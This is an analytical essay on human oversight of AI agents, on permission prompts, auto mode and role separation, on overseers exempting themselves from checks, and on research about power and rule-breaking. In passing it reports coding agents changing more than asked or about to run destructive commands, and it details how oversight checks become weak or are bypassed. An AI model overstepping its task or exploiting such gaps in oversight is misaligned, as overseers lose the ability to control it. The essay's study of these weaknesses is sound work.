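# Why overseers exempt themselves, and what that means for human oversight of AI

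## Human oversight of AI and the overseer who is also a user

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor an AI system in use and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. It is meant to reduce harm that testing and technical safeguards fail to prevent. Examples include a radiologist overruling an AI system's mistaken reading of a brain scan and a programmer refusing to let an AI coding tool delete a folder. The overseer is the person or body with the duty and authority to do this work. Governments and companies rely on human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classifies as high-risk.

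Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. On their account, an organisation has to assign this job to somebody, and oversight succeeds if harms become rarer or less severe. The overseer repeatedly monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act, and then intervenes or leaves the system alone. Any of these steps can fail. An overseer may never see the relevant information, may misread it, or may recognise a problem but lack the permission, skill or time to act. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish nominal oversight, which exists on paper, from effective oversight, which finds and stops errors. They warn in particular against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

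### The forms of oversight

Here, a human in the loop is a person who must approve an AI system's action before it takes effect. The check comes before any harm, but someone must spend time on every action, including the great majority that are harmless. The phrase is also used more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields: aviation, where the human is there to prevent accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's feedback helps to train the model.

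With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This takes less of the person's time per action than having a human in the loop, but it works only if the person notices trouble in time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) places both arrangements near the top of a five-step scale of user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The approver deals only with problems the system cannot solve alone and actions important enough to need approval. The observer can read the activity logs, but the only control available is an emergency off-switch.

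In a third form, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, people review results across many cases. Their example is a designer who tracks a model's performance and eventually retrains it. Some faults show up only at this scale. A hiring system may treat one group unfairly even though no single decision looks odd. But this review comes too late for the cases already decided. Gaube and colleagues add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces regulations and contracts.

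People combine these forms of oversight but use some more than others. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use AI to write code. About 63% said they required an approval or a warning before risky actions, and 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. Only 20% said they logged or audited what the system had done. These figures are self-reported and the sample may not be representative, but the gap is wide, and it means oversight depends mostly on a person's attention at the time. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also began oversight before the system ran, while configuring it and planning the task, and continued through later verification.

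### An agent asks for permission

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent reads files, runs programs and uses the results to choose its next step. This flexibility is the main appeal of agents, but it also makes testing before release insufficient because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Someone or something also has to judge the actions as the agent takes them.

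Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in the checkout page of an online shop. The agent reads the code, makes a change and then needs to test it. In Manual mode, it stops here and displays a box with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. This is a permission prompt, an agent's request for its user to approve one action before it runs.

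The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation offers four answers. A plain yes runs the command once. A no refuses it and also ends the agent's turn, unless the programmer attaches a reason. Another answer is yes with an instruction not to ask again, which saves a rule that lets any command beginning with the same two words run without a prompt, for the rest of the session and in every later one on the same project. The last answer approves the command and moves the session into auto mode, where a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the programmer's place.

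So two of the four answers settle the current request and also change the rule about when the agent has to ask. The standing rule covers more than a hurried reader might think, because it matches the wording of a command. The effect of `npm test` depends on a script inside the project, and the agent may have edited that script since.

Wu and colleagues explain why inspecting the finished code can miss harmful actions an agent took while running freely. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code that the programmer later reviews. The prompt may be a person's only chance to see such an action before it happens.

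Other agents work similarly. OpenAI's policies for its agent Codex range from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking, and the user reviews any prompts by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* records that in the spring of 2026 Claude Code still asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions would start in auto mode from 14 August. One reason it gave was that developers were having to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in the middle of other work. By late November, according to Anthropic, auto mode was the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In auto mode a machine does the reviewing, but the user usually still decides whether to use it. They can switch modes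 during a session with a keystroke unless an administrator has disabled the option.

### Three roles in one person

In any check on someone's work, one party wants the result, a second examines it, and a third has decided what needs examining. Banks traditionally keep these roles separate. When a clerk wants to send a customer's payment above a limit set by head office, a colleague must countersign it. Months later, an auditor from another department reviews a sample of the clerk's transactions. The clerk cannot raise the limit, and the auditor is paid to spend time on the review and gains nothing from fast payments.

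| | A payment at a bank | A command run by a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the result | The clerk | The programmer |
| Who checks it | A colleague, and later an auditor | The programmer |
| Who sets the rule | Head office | The programmer, within any limits an employer has fixed |
| Who loses working time to the check | The colleague and the auditor, whose job it is; the clerk waits | The programmer |

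The bank in this comparison is idealised, since real auditors also have deadlines and colleagues sign things for each other without reading them. Still, a clerk can skip the check only if someone else cooperates or is careless, whereas the programmer can skip it alone.

A user-overseer is someone who uses an AI system for their own work and must also check it. Gaube and colleagues' scheme allows for this because its positions are roles, and one person may fill several. In their worked example, a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool and overrules it when it errs, though a senior radiologist also audits the decisions. Mitchell and colleagues see the double role as the central difficulty with agents. A user has to pursue their own goal while granting permissions, judging each step for accuracy and safety, and anticipating its possible consequences.

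Combining the two roles is awkward because of friction, meaning the time, interruption and effort that a check demands of the person who carries it out. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about permission requests. One explained that checking each request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 80% of developers named finishing tasks faster among their main reasons for using agents. Half of them said both that agents had lightened their workload and that at least five of ten supervising activities were very or extremely demanding. The person who saves time by using an agent also has to check its work, and can save more time by checking less.

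Some friction is useful. An agent that never asks questions may keep working from a wrong assumption and leave its user with hours of repair. Mitchell and colleagues want designers to add friction at chosen points because a small obstacle can force a person to think. For instance, users could write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The problem is who can remove this friction.

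Still, there are advantages to having the user as overseer. Nobody knows better than the programmer what the agent was supposed to do, and the programmer is the first to suffer if it wrecks the project. An outside inspector would have to reconstruct the purpose of each command. The reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for intervening are consistent with this. While 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked, 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may just be rarer, but the figures are also what one would expect if developers watch first for threats to their own goals, which don't cover everyone a mistake can hurt. About half of the respondents worked on projects with sensitive data, and 32% worked on systems whose failure could cause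 physical, medical or operational harm, much of it to strangers.

The technology does not require the same person to use an AI and oversee it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend "role separation", under which the person overseeing an output never benefits from its approval. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a working example. Copilot is an agent that proposes changes to a shared store of code. If a project requires approvals before a change goes in, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count, and another reviewer must approve. Employers can also set the rules instead of leaving them to users. Claude Code accepts managed settings, which an organisation's administrators install and individual users cannot override. These settings can forbid particular commands or disable the mode that skips prompts.

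Both devices have limits. GitHub's rule applies only to projects that have chosen to require approvals, and it covers only the finished code, so it would not catch a command that leaked a password while the code was being written. Managed settings work only if an employer writes them. A third of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues answered as freelancers or independents, and many of them presumably have no administrator above them. Only 21% of all respondents said they relied on another developer to review the code that agents produced.

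### The argument against relying on the overseer

The position of the user-overseer suggests a general argument about human oversight. It has four premises.

1. People with authority over a rule tend to release themselves from it. This is self-exemption: using one's authority over a rule to escape it oneself while it stays in force for others.
2. Overseers of AI are often heavy users of the systems they oversee, and they bear the friction of each check themselves.
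3. Checks that overseers keep in force but carry out in haste catch little. Their catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that they stop, is low.
4. Little outside the overseer corrects this. Employers, regulators and the design of the software seldom bring a skipped or hurried check to light, or make it good.

Therefore a human in the loop is a weak safeguard where the overseer wants speed.

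The first two premises, one describing a tendency and the other a motive, together predict that overseers will drop or weaken checks. A defender of human oversight could reply that most overseers keep the prompt switched on and at least glance at it, which the third premise is meant to rebut. The fourth rules out the remaining objection, that a later check would limit the damage, as an auditor limits the damage from a bank clerk's haste.

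The links between these steps are weaker than the list suggests. Self-exemption involves a rule that still applies to other people. A team leader who makes everyone else answer prompts but turns them off on their own machine is a clear example. When a freelancer turns them off on a private laptop, the rule applies to nobody else, and the freelancer may only be changing a setting. If most user-overseers resemble the freelancer, research on how powerful people treat rules may have little bearing on them, and the argument would have to rest on friction alone.

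Overseers may also miss errors when they are not in a hurry. Someone who has watched a system work correctly a thousand times may stop noticing what is on the screen, without trying to save time or deciding to skip anything. They would catch as few errors as an overseer who cuts corners, but they would need a different remedy, because removing the pressure for speed would help them much less.

The conclusion also doesn't cover overseers who have time to look and no stake in the output, like the second reviewer on GitHub. And a weak check has to be judged against the alternatives and the time it takes. A check that stops one bad action in five could be worth having if it took almost no time and no better one were available, but not if it took an hour a day and convinced everyone else that the problem was being handled.

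## What counts as self-exemption

John Locke, the 17th-century English philosopher, thought it unwise to let the people who make laws also carry them out. That would be "too great a temptation to human frailty", he wrote in a passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *Learning Journey*, because such people could exempt themselves from their own laws. Locke's worry contains all three of the conditions that self-exemption requires:

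1. The person has authority over a rule or its enforcement.
2. They use that authority to escape the rule.
3. They leave it in force for other people.

Workarounds don't count as self-exemption, because self-exemption requires authority over the rule or its enforcement. Suppose a company blocks a chatbot on its network and an analyst opens it on a personal phone. The analyst has evaded the rule but has no authority over it, and the company can discipline them if it finds out. Ability is easy to confuse with authority in software, where every user may be able to change a setting that company policy tells them to leave alone. Authority over enforcement is enough, though. A police chief doesn't write the speed limit but may be able to cancel their own speeding ticket.

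Self-exemption also requires the person to use their authority. A police chief who speeds on an empty road has broken the law as any driver might, and exempts themselves only if they have the ticket cancelled. An omission can count too, as when the head of a compliance team leaves their own trades out of the sample the team inspects. Inattention does not count, because an overseer who means to check an action and misses the error hasn't released themselves from anything. Self-exemption and inattention can be hard to tell apart from outside, because deliberately approving an action without reading it produces the same click and log entry as approving it after an absent-minded glance.

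Finally, the rule has to stay in force for others. An agency head who lifts a ban on ChatGPT for the whole staff has repealed it, perhaps unwisely, but everyone can see the change and argue about it. After a self-exemption, the rule still looks intact. Staff keep obeying it, and an outsider who asks whether the agency has such a rule will be told that it does.

### Override, intervention and hypocrisy

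Auditors have long dealt with a problem closely related to self-exemption. IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees. One reason is that managers can often override the controls meant to stop their staff from committing similar frauds.

Management override differs slightly from self-exemption. COSO, a joint initiative of five private-sector organisations that publishes guidance on internal control, defines override as overruling a prescribed policy for an illegitimate purpose, to gain personally or to make the organisation's finances or compliance look better. Self-exemption requires no bad motive. Also, a manager who approves a subordinate's false invoice to meet a sales target has overridden a control, but hasn't necessarily escaped a rule that applied to the manager.

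COSO contrasts override with management intervention, in which managers depart from a control for a legitimate purpose, such as handling an unusual transaction that the procedure would handle badly. Managers generally intervene openly, following a policy or telling the appropriate people, whereas they usually leave overrides undocumented and intend to conceal them. An overseer who skips checks to save time fits neither description well. They are not falsifying anything, but they are not dealing with a rare event either, because the time pressure is daily. This is a reason to keep "self-exemption" as a neutral term, which also leaves open the question of how often it is justified.

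Hypocrisy in judgement means holding others to a stricter standard than oneself. A manager may think it reckless of a colleague to approve an AI agent's commands unread, yet find it understandable in themselves because they were busy. This differs from self-exemption because it requires no authority and need not lead to any act. Self-exemption can also occur without hypocrisy, as when an official escapes a rule and freely admits that this is wrong. An experiment that asks people to rate misconduct therefore measures hypocrisy and gives only indirect evidence about who would exempt themselves.

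### The acting cyber chief and ChatGPT

A recent American case shows how much the second condition can matter. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In 2025, DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees out of concern that sensitive information could leave federal systems. Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director in May of that year.

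TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarises what DHS officials told Politico. Soon after arriving, Gottumukkala personally asked for special permission to use ChatGPT. He received it, and then reportedly uploaded contracting documents to the public version. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only", which restricts their release. The uploads set off several automated security warnings. Senior DHS officials then reviewed whether the uploads had done any damage, but their conclusions were not public when the story appeared in January 2026.

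CISA gave a milder account. Its director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, told Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". The agency said he last used it in mid-July under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. One of Politico's sources dated several of the warnings to the first week of August, and the public accounts don't resolve the difference.

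The block stayed in place for most staff, so the third condition holds. Gottumukkala also had the relevant authority. He had not imposed the department's block, but he ran the agency that applied it to its own employees. The dispute is over whether he used that authority to get permission. One official said he "forced CISA's hand". If McCarthy is right, and other employees could get the same permission on the same grounds, then Gottumukkala's rank made no difference and he received an ordinary exception.

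Who approved the request therefore matters. According to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*, it had to go to the Office of the Chief Information Officer at CISA, the agency Gottumukkala led. The office's staff may have judged the request honestly, but refusing it would have meant refusing the head of their own agency, so their permission was not independent. TechRepublic reports that Gottumukkala later tried to remove the chief information officer, Bob Costello, but other political appointees blocked the move. Although nothing in the reporting ties this attempt to ChatGPT, it illustrates the problem with asking a subordinate for an exception.

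Approval from someone above CISA would make it harder to call this self-exemption, and the phrase "DHS controls" suggests that the department may have been involved. DHS's *Waivers and Exceptions Request Form* (2008) directed such requests to the department's chief information security officer, outside the agency that wanted the exception, but the form may not have applied in 2025. In February 2026 Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Gottumukkala for the reasons behind the request, the records of its approval, any guidance he had received, and the scope of his use. Those records could settle the question. Without them, we can say only that Gottumukkala had permission and that nobody has shown it was independent.

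Permission to use ChatGPT also does not include permission to upload restricted documents to it. McCarthy's statement is about access to the tool and does not address the files. Gottumukkala did not escape enforcement in this case, because the department's monitoring still covered him and the warnings led to a review by people he did not command. By the end of February he had moved to a post at DHS headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) linked the move to wider doubts about his qualifications, while a senior DHS official praised his work, so the move is weak evidence that anyone penalised him for the uploads.

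### What makes permission independent

An authorised exception is a release granted on stated grounds by someone independent of the person who benefits. American conflict-of-interest law offers a model. It barred federal employees from working on matters in which they had a financial interest, unless the official who appointed them determined in writing that the interest was too small to be likely to affect their work. In 1983 the Defense Department asked about a possible member of a presidential commission expected to advise on the MX missile. This person had a consulting contract, presumably worth at least $50,000, with one of the missile's main contractors. The Department of Justice's *Waiver of the Application of Conflict of Interest Laws* (1983) concluded that the power to grant a waiver belonged to the President, who appointed the members, and by delegation to the President's counsel,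 neither of whom the member could dismiss.

A superior who decides on a request for an exemption doesn't have to fear retaliation, but may have other reasons to grant it. An appointing official has usually chosen the person who needs the exemption and may want them to start work. An engineering manager has nothing to fear from a programmer who asks to skip checks, but may have a deadline that depends on the programmer's speed. To be independent, the person who grants an exemption must be safe from retaliation by the beneficiary and gain little from granting it.

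Few real arrangements manage both. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, let each agency's chief AI officer waive safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The officer had to assess the system and find in writing that following the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer also had to recertify each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed. But the same officer was also responsible for promoting the agency's adoption of AI. The disclosure rules partly make up for this, because outsiders can challenge a poor waiver once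 they know about it, though not before it takes effect.

### Four test cases

**A doctor skips hand washing in an emergency.** The patient has stopped breathing, and the doctor goes straight to the bed. The doctor has broken the hospital's hygiene rule only if it makes no exception for emergencies, and even then this isn't self-exemption, because the doctor isn't using any authority over the rule. A nurse who reached the bed first would have done the same and had the same excuse. By contrast, a head of infection control who skipped washing on routine rounds and told the staff who record lapses not to record it would be self-exempting.

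**A programmer turns off permission prompts on their own machine.** A freelancer who does this on a private laptop does not meet the third condition, while a team leader who does it but still makes everyone else answer prompts meets all three. An employee whose company requires prompts but has not locked the setting can turn them off without having the authority to change the policy, so this is a workaround, like the analyst's phone.

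A less visible variant is harder to classify. Suppose the company tells all its developers to review every command, but the employee leaves the prompts on and deliberately approves each command without reading it. The employee has authority over enforcement, because the company has made their approval the check. They use that authority to escape the duty to review, which still binds their colleagues. This meets the three conditions for self-exemption, even though switching the prompts off altogether would only have been a workaround. But the authority is limited, since every colleague has the same power over their own prompts, and findings about people at the top of a hierarchy may not apply to someone who supervises only software.

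**An administrator turns off prompts on a shared system.** If the administrator requires prompts on every account and removes them only from their own, all three conditions clearly hold. Other people bear much of the risk, since an agent running with an administrator's permissions may be able to change or delete their files. Removing the prompts for everybody is a repeal rather than a self-exemption, even though it probably puts the system in more danger. The definition identifies unequal treatment under a rule, which is a poor measure of how much harm a decision can do.

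**A company relaxes its own safety policy.** Suppose an AI developer has promised to run certain tests before releasing any model, then rewrites the promise to require fewer. If the policy bound only the company, it has repealed its own rule rather than exempted itself from it, because no one else is still held to the old rule. It may have let down people who relied on the promise, but that is a different complaint. It would be self-exemption if the policy stayed the same and the chief executive waived the tests for one favoured product while other teams still had to run them. It would also be self-exemption if the company could set conditions for others, such as the businesses that build on its models, and held them to a standard it had dropped for itself.

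### When the overseer knows more

Some exemptions seem right. People write rules for typical cases, and an experienced overseer may see that a case is not typical. A ban on all exceptions would sometimes force people to cause harm they could foresee. Locke distrusted lawmakers who exempt themselves, but he argued in the *Second Treatise* that the executive needs some discretion because legislators cannot foresee everything. COSO defends management intervention on similar grounds, since nobody can anticipate every risk when designing a process.

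The argument works only if the overseer's knowledge reduces the danger that the rule guards against. Gottumukkala had been South Dakota's chief information officer and presumably knew more about data security than most of the staff the block covered. But a document uploaded to a public chatbot leaves the federal network whoever uploads it. DHS also had its own chatbot, configured to keep such material inside the network, so a need for AI assistance would not by itself have justified the exception. Similarly, a skilled programmer is better than a novice at spotting a dangerous command, but only if they look at it, which they stop doing when they turn off the prompts. If the programmer instead uses their skill to confine the agent to a disposable copy of the project, a bad command can destroy less, and there is a real case for fewer prompts.

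A reason for exempting one person from a check should also exempt anyone else it applies to. If a director may skip a check because they understand the system, a junior engineer who understands it equally well may skip it too. A director who would refuse the engineer is relying on rank rather than understanding.

Even when there is a good reason to skip a check, overseers who would save time by skipping it are badly placed to decide whether they are expert enough to do so. Having someone else vouch for them is not enough either. In its 1983 opinion, the Department of Justice advised against basing waivers on a person's reputation for integrity, partly because such judgements are subjective and partly because a refusal would then look like an accusation. A reputation for competence raises the same difficulties. Refusing a senior colleague and defending an approval are both easier when the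 request is about particular facts: which system, which data, for how long, and what will replace the missing check.

A justified exception rests on knowledge or circumstances that lower the risk, or that make following the rule more dangerous than breaking it. It would be open to anyone in the same position. Someone independent agrees to it, and it has a written scope and an end date. In an emergency, agreement has to wait, so the doctor at the bedside acts first and explains afterwards. A self-exemption may meet every part of this test except independent agreement. It may even be the right decision, but other people can rely only on the beneficiary's claim that it is.

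The person who grants independent agreement may understand the work less well than the overseer, and the overseer has to wait for an answer. When a coding agent asks permission hundreds of times a day, the programmer can't reasonably apply for a separate exception for each prompt. Any workable exception has to cover a whole class of actions for a set period, such as all commands that only read files in one project, for a month. Someone other than the programmer can review an exception like that in a few minutes. But if the same "emergency" comes up every afternoon, the rule is probably wrong, and whoever is responsible for it should change it for everyone.

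## Do people in authority break their own rules more often, and why?

The argument against relying on overseers begins with the claim that people with authority over a rule tend to exempt themselves from it. A direct test would compare how often people who control a rule escape it with how often people who are only subject to the same rule do. Researchers have rarely done that. Most studies instead compare people of high and low rank, and they count broken rules of every kind, whether or not the rule-breaker had any say over the rule. Their results bear on the claim only indirectly, and they don't all agree.

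### Hand washing by rank

Hospitals are a convenient place to study this because the same hygiene rule covers everyone from surgeons to cleaners, and observers can see who follows it. Yow, Callery and Vearncombe (2011), in *Significant heterogeneity in hand hygiene compliance between different physician groups*, reported an audit of a 1,185-bed teaching hospital in Toronto. Between October 2010 and February 2011, trained auditors watched 8,337 occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands. Staff did so 79% of the time. Physicians, who accounted for 15% of the occasions, did so 65% of the time, which puts the rate for everyone else at about 82%.

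Senior doctors complied more often than junior ones, even though theirs is the most prestigious profession and seems to take the rule least seriously. Senior staff physicians complied 71% of the time, against 61% for the residents and fellows who rank below them. Medical students came in between at 67%, though the auditors observed them on only 113 occasions. If rising in rank made people less likely to follow the rule, the senior doctors should have done worst.

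The audit covers a single hospital and doesn't adjust for the tasks each group was doing, so residents may have had more of the hurried work. When the auditors were unsure of a doctor's grade, they asked, so some doctors knew that someone was watching, and the senior ones may have been quicker to notice.

Not every study finds lower compliance among physicians, though Yow and colleagues describe it as a consistent finding. Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, observed staff in a Chicago hospital. Physicians washed on 32% of the occasions that called for it and other staff on 37%, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers also ranked staff, from attending physicians down to housekeepers and porters. The odds of washing for the highest-ranking person in a room were 0.6 times those for someone who had entered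 alone. The p-value was 0.07, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if rank made no difference.

People don't need authority over the hygiene rule to skip washing their hands, so these studies can only show whether high status makes people less obedient. In Toronto, at least, profession affected compliance more than seniority did, and more senior people were more likely to follow the rule.

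### Fraud and unapproved AI

Fraud is far more serious than skipping a check for convenience. A manager who invents a supplier has to plan the theft and hide it, while an overseer who approves a command without reading it saves a few seconds and may think nothing of it. Research on fraud is therefore of little help in explaining why an overseer would skip a check, but it is more useful for understanding what happens when people can get around controls.

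The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members about frauds they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, in 143 countries and territories.

| Rank of the fraudster | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
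| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

Owners and executives probably make up much less than 16% of most workforces, so they appear to commit more than their share of fraud. But employers are more likely to call in a professional investigator when a lot of money has gone missing, and senior people can reach larger sums. That would inflate their share of the cases even if they stole no more often than anyone else. Stronger evidence is that executives' frauds ran nearly three times as long before detection as those of ordinary employees, as we'd expect if fewer people check an executive's work or dare to question it. More elaborate schemes might also take longer to uncover.

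ACFE also asked the investigators which weakness in the organisation's controls had contributed most. A third of them named a lack of controls, 19% an override of existing controls, and 18% a lack of management review. The share naming override was 19% or 20% at every level of seniority, so the figures don't support the idea that override is mainly a habit of people at the top. The investigators may have counted any way of getting round a control as an override, whereas an auditor would reserve the word for managers.

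Surveys of "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use at work without their employer's approval, are closer to the subject but weaker as evidence. UpGuard, which sells cyber-risk monitoring, surveyed 1,500 security leaders and other employees in seven countries in 2024. CIO Dive reported that more than 80% of workers said they used unapproved tools, as did nearly 90% of security professionals, whose job is often to stop this. Security leaders were also far more likely than the average employee to use them regularly. In a survey by TrustedTech, which also sells related services, 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of the employees below them, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*.

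Both companies benefit if customers think the problem is large, and both relied on people's own reports. In UpGuard's data, executives had the highest rate of regular use, but mid-level managers and junior staff had the highest rate of any use, which is the opposite of what TrustedTech's figures suggest. Decision-makers may also use more AI of every kind, approved or not. And the surveys don't distinguish a security chief who uses a tool they banned from an executive in another department who had no say in the ban. Only the security chief could be exempting themselves. The surveys make it plausible that some people who enforce AI rules also break them, but they can't show that authority is the reason.

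### Power as a cause

One possible reason is that power makes people stricter with others and more lenient with themselves, as Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky proposed in *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010). On their account, powerful people focus more on what they could gain from an action and worry less about disapproval, which normally keeps self-interest in check. They also feel entitled to tell others how to behave. The researchers tested this in five experiments on Dutch students.

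In Experiment 1, 61 students recalled an experience of having either a lot of power or very little. Half of them then rated how acceptable it is to overstate travel expenses. The rest rolled two ten-sided dice in a closed cubicle to determine how many tickets they would get in a cash lottery, and reported the result themselves. Honest reports should average about 50, so a much higher group average would probably mean that some students had lied, though nobody could tell which ones. Students who had recalled having a lot of power were somewhat less tolerant of overstated expenses than those who had recalled having little (p = 0.08), and they claimed more lottery tickets (p = 0.04).

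Lammers and colleagues recognised that their first experiment compared opinions about one kind of cheating with behaviour in another. In Experiments 2 to 4, they therefore asked each student about a single offence, committed either by other people or by the student. The offences were speeding on a quiet road when late for an appointment, leaving spare-time earnings off a tax return, and keeping an abandoned stolen bicycle. The researchers also varied how they created a sense of power. In one experiment students played a prime minister or a civil servant in a simulated government, in another they recalled an experience as before, and in another they solved a word puzzle that brought power to mind. Each time, the students with power excused the offence more readily in themselves than in others. Those without power did not, and in two of the experiments they were harder on themselves.

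In Experiment 5, Lammers and colleagues asked 105 students to recall a time when they had power or lacked it, and when they either deserved that position or didn't. Students who recalled deserved power again tended to judge themselves less harshly than others (p = 0.06), while those who recalled undeserved power judged themselves more harshly than they judged others. The researchers concluded that the double standard comes from a feeling of entitlement. If they are right, formally appointing someone as an overseer could make the problem worse by making them feel that they deserve their authority.

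These experiments are limited evidence for such a broad claim, though. Four of the five measured hypocrisy in judgement, which can exist without anybody escaping a rule. The dice game did involve cheating, but no student had authority over the rules of the lottery. The samples were also small. Yong (2010), in *Power breed hypocrisy*, gives 42, 88 and 42 participants for Experiments 2 to 4, and each experiment divided its students into four groups, so some groups had only about ten people. Many of the key p-values fall between 0.02 and 0.08, and small studies with borderline results often fail to replicate with larger samples.

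Another reason for caution is that Diederik Stapel, the second author, was later found to have committed extensive research fraud. Three university committees examined his 137 publications. Levelt (2013), who chaired one of the committees, reported that they found fraud in 55 and serious evidence of it in another 10. According to Univers' *Levelt*, an article on the final report in Tilburg University's campus newspaper, none of his co-authors took a direct part in the fraud.

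The hypocrisy paper seems to have survived this inquiry. In a statement reproduced in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, Lammers wrote that the Levelt committee had cleared all his work on power, because he had collected the data himself or with co-authors other than Stapel. He said Stapel had misled him over one paper on a different subject, racism in legal decisions, which was being retracted. Lammers is an interested party, but his account is consistent with what he said before the inquiry finished. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) quoted him that October as having doubts about only one article. The publisher's page for *Power Increases Hypocrisy* also has no retraction notice. So there is no good reason to think anyone invented the data, but honest data from small samples can still mislead.

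Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, an entry in a replication database, covers a related paper by Lammers, Stapel and another colleague. A repeat of one of that paper's studies partly reproduced the effect of power on stereotyping but not its effect on people's readiness to act. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) ran a closer test. They gave 178 working adults in Britain much the same recall exercise, then a chance to lie for money about how many puzzles they had solved. People who recalled having power reported feeling far more in control than those who recalled lacking it, but they did not cheat detectably more (p = 0.40).

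Lammers and others have since argued that the recall exercise works only on people who can easily remember an experience of power, which might explain some of the failures. It might also mean that the exercise is a poor stand-in for having a powerful job. Someone who has run a department for ten years doesn't need to be reminded of having power, and could be affected in ways that five minutes of writing can't reproduce.

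### Selection of people who already break rules

People in power might also break rules more often because they were already more inclined to do so before they gained power. Kim and Guinote tested this idea in five studies with 1,366 participants in total. They measured dominance, a lasting tendency to get one's way by being forceful and assertive, with questions such as whether others know it is better to let the person have their way. They expected dominance to predict dishonesty better than power did.

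Dominance predicted dishonesty fairly consistently. Students who scored higher on dominance claimed better dice rolls when the rolls earned them raffle tickets (a correlation of 0.26). In the puzzle study, more dominant people also cheated more, although the link weakened once Kim and Guinote controlled for how much people wanted to do well. The effects of power were inconsistent. When the experimenters randomly assigned students to be managers or assistants in an imaginary art gallery, the managers were, if anything, less willing to excuse dishonesty. Kim and Guinote think being given status may have made the managers feel responsible.

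Two of the studies were about power in real jobs. In one, 179 employees rolled a virtual die five times and needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for a well-paid extra task. The program always gave them a total of 12, so the 35% who claimed 14 or more were lying. In the other, members of local Facebook groups reported in the summer of 2020 how often they had broken Covid-19 lockdown rules. In both studies, people with supervisory jobs broke the rules somewhat more and scored higher on dominance, but the link between power and rule-breaking was no longer statistically significant once dominance was taken into account.

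Kim and Guinote conclude that the link between power and rule-breaking may come from self-selection rather than from power, but their data support a weaker claim. When they controlled for dominance and prestige, the estimated effect of power fell by about a sixth in both studies, from 0.360 to 0.299 in the dice study and from 0.121 to 0.103 in the lockdown study. The effect was no longer statistically significant, but most of the estimate remained, and the samples are too small to establish whether what remained is real. In the lockdown study, power and personality may also have worked together. Dominant people broke more rules if they supervised others at work, but not if they didn't, although this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

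These two studies also can't show whether the personality or the job came first, because they measured both at the same time. A few years in charge might make anyone more forceful. A study summarised in National Affairs' *the dark side* suggests that character is only part of the explanation. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial decisions at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from "the corruptive effect of power".

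Breaking rules might even help people gain authority. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* describes four experiments by Van Kleef and colleagues in which people seemed more powerful to observers when they took someone else's coffee, broke bookkeeping rules, dropped ash on the floor or put their feet on a table. If colleagues mistake rule-breaking for leadership, they may promote the wrong people. But someone who looks powerful to a stranger for a few minutes won't necessarily be promoted.

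### Opportunity, weak enforcement and confidence

None of this applies well to a programmer who works alone with a coding agent, because they have no subordinates and nobody selected them for a position of power. Other explanations fit them better and also apply to people at the top of hierarchies.

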